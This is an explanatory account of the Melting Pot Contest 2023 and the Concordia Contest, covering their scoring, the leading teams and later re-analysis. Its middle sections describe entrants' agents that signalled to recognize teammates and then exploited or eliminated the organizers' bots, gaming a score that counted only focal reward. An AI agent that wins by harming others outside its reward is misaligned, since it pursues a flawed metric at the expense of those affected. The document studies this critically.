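Smaller images may have had a drawback that did not show up in the organizers' tests. A single pixel may not show which way a player is facing, which matters in games where players fire beams at one another. The team monkey_king, which wrote its agents' rules by hand, used the full image and read each player's direction from the colours of particular pixels. Qin and colleagues used the 11 by 11 version and later listed perceiving orientation among their system's shortcomings. They may have overlooked orientation, as the appendix suggests, but the smaller image would have made it harder to recover.

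### Computing power in evaluation

AIcrowd ran the submissions on Amazon's cloud servers. Each focal agent had one virtual processor core and 3 gigabytes of memory, and all the agents in a scenario shared a machine with 8 or 16 cores. During development, a population had 15 minutes to complete its four episodes in each scenario, or less than four minutes per episode. The limit suggested in the official rules was much looser, "such as 24 hours or 100 million steps per episode". Teams could make two submissions a day and were allowed five failed ones.

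These limits applied only to playing the games. Teams trained their agents on their own or rented machines for as long as they liked. A team with a large budget could therefore train longer and try more ideas, but its submitted agents still had to choose their moves quickly on a single core.

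## What the scoring rule rewarded

The contest attracted more than 600 people in over 100 teams. Trivedi and colleagues report that 73 teams submitted agents in the development phase and 23 took part in the final. A score above 1.0 meant beating the best baselines overall. Eight of the 73 teams achieved this on the public scenarios, and eight of the 23 finalists did on the 51 hidden scenarios. The successful entries included agents that followed hand-written rules, agents trained by reinforcement learning with extra rewards, and agents that combined learning with imitation. In 2024, the organizers still saw plenty of room for higher scores in most of the suite's scenarios.

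### The leading teams

Marlshmallows won with rules its members wrote by hand for each game. Trivedi and colleagues identify the winning entry by its method, and their description matches the one for Marlshmallows in the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*. They credit much of the entry's success to repeated revision. The developers watched their agents play, found where they did badly, and changed the rules. This worked because the games are fairly easy for a person to understand. The organizers thought trained agents might have had the advantage in games with more intricate rules.

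Qin and colleagues write that their team, rookie, came second. Elsewhere, their paper places the team "currently in the top 5", but they probably wrote that before the final results. Their account also fits the organizers' finding that both of the top two teams did very badly in some games, since rookie had swapped the codes for red and blue in Allelopathic Harvest, a game about colours, and noticed only on the last day.

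The third-placed team is harder to identify because Trivedi and colleagues number the teams in their analysis instead of naming them, and the conference programme lists talks by eight teams without ranking them.

### How agents recognized their teammates

The bots' rewards did not count, so an agent that could tell which players were its teammates could help them and take what it could from the bots. Several teams therefore had their agents use moves as signals to recognize one another.

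In Territory: Rooms, the Marlshmallows agents began each episode by turning and firing the wall-claiming beam in a fixed sequence, and they treated any neighbour that did not do the same as a bot. An agent could usually see only four of the eight other players at the start, so players that met later had to signal to each other too. A bot might also happen to fire the beam, but a teammate used it only to greet the eight other players, so the rules treated any player that fired it more than eight times as a bot.

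The agents then claimed any walls that were free or belonged to bots, and from time step 70 they broke through walls to find more. When they could reach a bot, they tried to get it within range of the beam that removes players from the game. They stayed out of the bot's own range or took advantage of the pause after it fired. The agents could tell from the signal only whether a player was on their team, not how it behaved, so a harmless, inactive bot would fail the test just as an aggressive one would.

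In Clean Up, teams used similar signals to share out the work. The agents of monkey_king, another team that wrote its rules by hand, spent the first 30 time steps forming a line by the river. Each then took a role that depended on its place in the line and the number of teammates:

| Focal agents in the line | Full-time cleaners | Agents that clean when needed | Agents that only eat |
|---|---|---|---|
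| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 or more | 1 | 1 | The rest |

The Marlshmallows agents lined up along the western wall, and at time step 35 the two nearest the water became cleaners. A cleaner left for the orchard if it had seen no pollution for 20 steps or if it had seen enough other players in the water. The threshold was two players for one cleaner and three for the other, presumably so that both would not leave at once. A cleaner in the orchard went back to work if it saw no apples for three steps.

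These line-ups were a way around the random draw of focal players, because identical agents that could recognize one another could divide the work after the game began. This was cooperation, but only within the agents' own team.

### How the learning teams approached the same problem

MeltingTeam relied on reinforcement learning. In Clean Up, each of its agents trained on the average reward of the whole group, so it benefited whenever any of them ate an apple. The agents also earned a bonus for removing pollution. The team kept this bonus smaller than the reward for an apple so that the agents would not treat cleaning as the goal. For Territory: Rooms, the team trained its agents in stages. A single agent first explored a map full of idle players. Then two agents, and finally three or four, learned together to fight and defend themselves.

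In the Prisoner's Dilemma, MeltingTeam believed the ideal strategy was to cooperate with teammates and defect against bots. But the team found the two groups hard to tell apart from images and ran out of time to train agents that could. So it trained its agents to cooperate with everybody, by giving them 3 points for mutual cooperation and nothing for any other outcome. It also penalized agents for taking more than one item, because some had been collecting everything and leaving the others with nothing to play with.

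Rookie combined learning with strategies set by hand. It trained its agents on the sum of their rewards, using a method that estimates how much each agent contributes to the total. In Territory: Rooms, the agents first painted only the middle of their four walls, as a signal to teammates, and then tried to take over other players' territory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the team wanted its agents to cooperate with one another but cooperate only weakly with bots, or defect against them.

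Both teams had therefore noticed the same incentive as the teams that wrote rules. Part of the difference was that a programmer can add a recognition signal in a few lines of code, but a learning agent has to discover one or have one added by hand.

### What happened to the bots

Trivedi and colleagues compared what the focal agents and the bots earned in the 12 highest-ranked entries. Entries whose focal agents earned high returns often left the bots with low ones, and the problem was especially severe among entries with hand-written rules. The organizers also watched videos of the games. In one from Territory: Rooms, two focal agents worked together to eliminate the only bot and then shared the territory.

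A low return for the bots does not prove exploitation, because an agent that fends off an aggressor in Territory: Rooms also lowers the aggressor's return. The organizers had included aggressors to test this kind of defence. The videos are better evidence because they show who attacked whom, but they don't show how common exploitation was.

The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes a more ambiguous case from Clean Up, in which the bots clean if a focal agent starts cleaning. The focal agents lined up to recognize one another, prompted the bots to clean, and then spent all their time eating. The organizers did not consider this necessarily antisocial. The bots' cleaning helps the orchard, but the focal agents contributed little themselves, and the apples they ate still counted in full toward their score.

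The top two teams also did extremely well in a few of the four games and badly in others. The organizers thought this was probably due to overfitting, or tailoring agents too closely to particular games. Trivedi and colleagues profiled eight submissions in more detail, and the winner had the weakest estimated ability of the eight in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The winner's rules may explain why. Its agents collected red items, which stand for defection, whenever they could see any, and started looking for an opponent once they had two. Under the game's payoffs, two such agents meeting with exactly two extra red items each would earn about 1.69 points apiece, compared with 2.69 if the extra items were green. Preferring red scores well against bots that always cooperate, but lowers scores in scenarios where the agents mostly meet one another.

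### The organizers' lessons

The organizers had expected that trained agents would not exploit the difference between focal agents and bots, and they had not anticipated hand-written rules that exploited loopholes. This explains the winning entry, but the plans of MeltingTeam and rookie suggest that banning hand-written rules would not have been enough. The score would still have rewarded any trained agent that learned to tell the two groups apart.

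Trivedi and colleagues also concluded that they should have ranked teams on each substrate separately, to stop a team from winning by doing very well on only a few. If one team came first on two substrates and twelfth on the other two, while another came fourth on all four, the second team would have the better average rank (4 against 6.5), however large the first team's winning margins. The change would have rewarded doing well across substrates, but a team could still have done so at the bots' expense.

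In their third lesson, the organizers wrote that they thought using several measures of social welfare would have done more to prevent antisocial behaviour. They suggested tracking the bots' average return in future, because a fall in it could reveal harmful side effects that the focal agents do not suffer themselves. They saw a parallel with the effects that AI agents might have on people in the real world.

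The ranking was statistically sound. The teams' 95% confidence intervals, which show the uncertainty in their average scores, overlapped very little. The order also held when the organizers switched to the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest. Scores were closer together on this measure, so unusually good or bad episodes had widened the gaps without changing the order. These checks give good reason to believe that the top teams were better at earning focal reward, but they do not test whether focal reward was a good measure of cooperation.

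### A closer look at the scores

In 2025, Tešić and colleagues analysed the results of 26 submissions on the 51 hidden scenarios to estimate which cooperative abilities the submissions had. Eight of the weaker submissions had played only 20 episodes per scenario, not the 80 that the contest report gives for the final.

The organizers had labelled each scenario for the presence or absence of 16 "demands", such as reciprocity or forgiveness. Partner choice, time pressure and ostracism always appeared together, as did teaching and sanctioning, which left 13 distinct patterns. Tešić and colleagues then kept only the demands associated with lower scores, because they reasoned that a genuine demand should make a scenario harder. The seven that remained were reciprocity, forgiveness, teaching, convention following, time pressure, being a visitor, and dealing with prosocial newcomers.

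Their model gives each submission an ability between 0 and 1 for each of the seven demands, plus a "base chance" that replaces the ability when a demand is absent. It predicts a score by multiplying the seven resulting numbers, so a weakness in one required ability lowers the whole prediction. The model is Bayesian, meaning that it starts with a range of possible values for each number and narrows the range to fit the observed scores.

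The higher-scoring entries had a higher base chance. One of the winning team's submissions had a base chance of 0.84, against 0.77 for a submission from team 9, one of the weaker teams. In a scenario with none of the seven demands, the model raises the base chance to the seventh power, which widens the gap. The predicted scores are about 0.29 and 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The abilities followed no such simple order. The winning team's same submission had an estimated reciprocity of 0.42, so the model predicts that its score would halve if a scenario called for reciprocity. A submission from team 4 had 0.83, slightly above its own base chance, so the same demand would barely change its score. The winner was far better as a visitor, however, with 0.97 against 0.52. Tešić and colleagues concluded that the leading entries probably gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not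 reward prosocial ability. Several learned entries also had a high base chance, so the pattern was not limited to hand-written rules.

This conclusion warrants caution because the researchers had kept only demands that went with lower scores, so entries were bound to do better, on average, where those demands were absent. The base chance also affects the prediction for almost every scenario, and a generally competent entry will tend to have a high base chance even if it never sought out scenarios without cooperation. Tešić and colleagues acknowledge general competence as a possible explanation.

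Some demands occurred in only a few scenarios, so the related abilities are hard to estimate. For several submissions, the labels predicted the scores poorly. The model also leaves out which game each scenario came from. If many of the scenarios that required reciprocity were Prisoner's Dilemma games, the winner's low reciprocity may partly reflect its trouble with that game.

The five researchers who did the re-analysis had all worked on the contest or its report. Leibo and Trivedi had helped organize the contest, Hernández-Orallo had been an adviser, and Tešić and Zhao had co-written the report. They had little to gain from finding fault with their own contest, which makes their criticism more credible, but nobody outside the group had checked the labels they based it on.

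### The Concordia Contest

Eight of the nine Melting Pot organizers later co-wrote the report on that contest's successor, the Concordia Contest, held at NeurIPS 2024. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest for agents built on large language models. The agents play characters in a text-based story, and a "game master" program decides what happens when they act. In one setting, workers decide whether to strike for higher wages, knowing that each can earn more by working while the others strike.

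| | Melting Pot, 2023 | Concordia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What entrants built | Complete agents, trained or hand-written | Code around a language model that all teams shared |
| Settings | Four games on a map | Five kinds of story |
| Intended basis of the score | Reward earned by focal agents | Success in achieving mutual gains |
| Partners in the final | Organizers' bots | Organizers' bots, then other leading entries |
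| Main ranking method | Average normalized score | Elo ratings |

The most important change was to the score. Smith and colleagues divided the possible strategies in each setting into cooperative and uncooperative ones, and based an agent's score on the share of players who cooperated jointly. An agent that gained by ruining its partners should therefore score badly. Smith and colleagues describe this rule as an ideal that the contest could only approximate, given its limited time and computing budget. The organizers also included some uncooperative partners in the final to check that agents could adapt when cooperating gained them nothing.

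Elo ratings, which come from chess, depend on which agent does better in each comparison, so they give less weight to the huge margins in a few settings that had helped the leading Melting Pot teams. The organizers checked the results with three other ranking methods, and the same three agents ranked highest each time. But these methods combine the same scores in different ways, so they do not provide the several measures of welfare that Trivedi and colleagues had recommended. The Cooperative AI Foundation named Taehun Cha, a doctoral student at Korea University, the winner.

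Before the contest began, the organizers also labelled the skills that each setting required, so the results could not influence the labels. Most of the labels were associated with lower scores. Persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points when a setting required them. Smith and colleagues took this as a sign that the contest tested the skills it was meant to test. In Melting Pot, by contrast, six of the 13 distinct labels had not been associated with lower scores.

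The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted agents. The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents clearly beat the organizers' "rational agent" baseline. All of them used Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters that was small even for its time, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

Several entrants reported that their agents had scored much higher in development than in the final. Smith and colleagues accept that overfitting to the public scenarios may partly explain the low final scores. The final had only 14 hidden scenarios, compared with 51 in Melting Pot.
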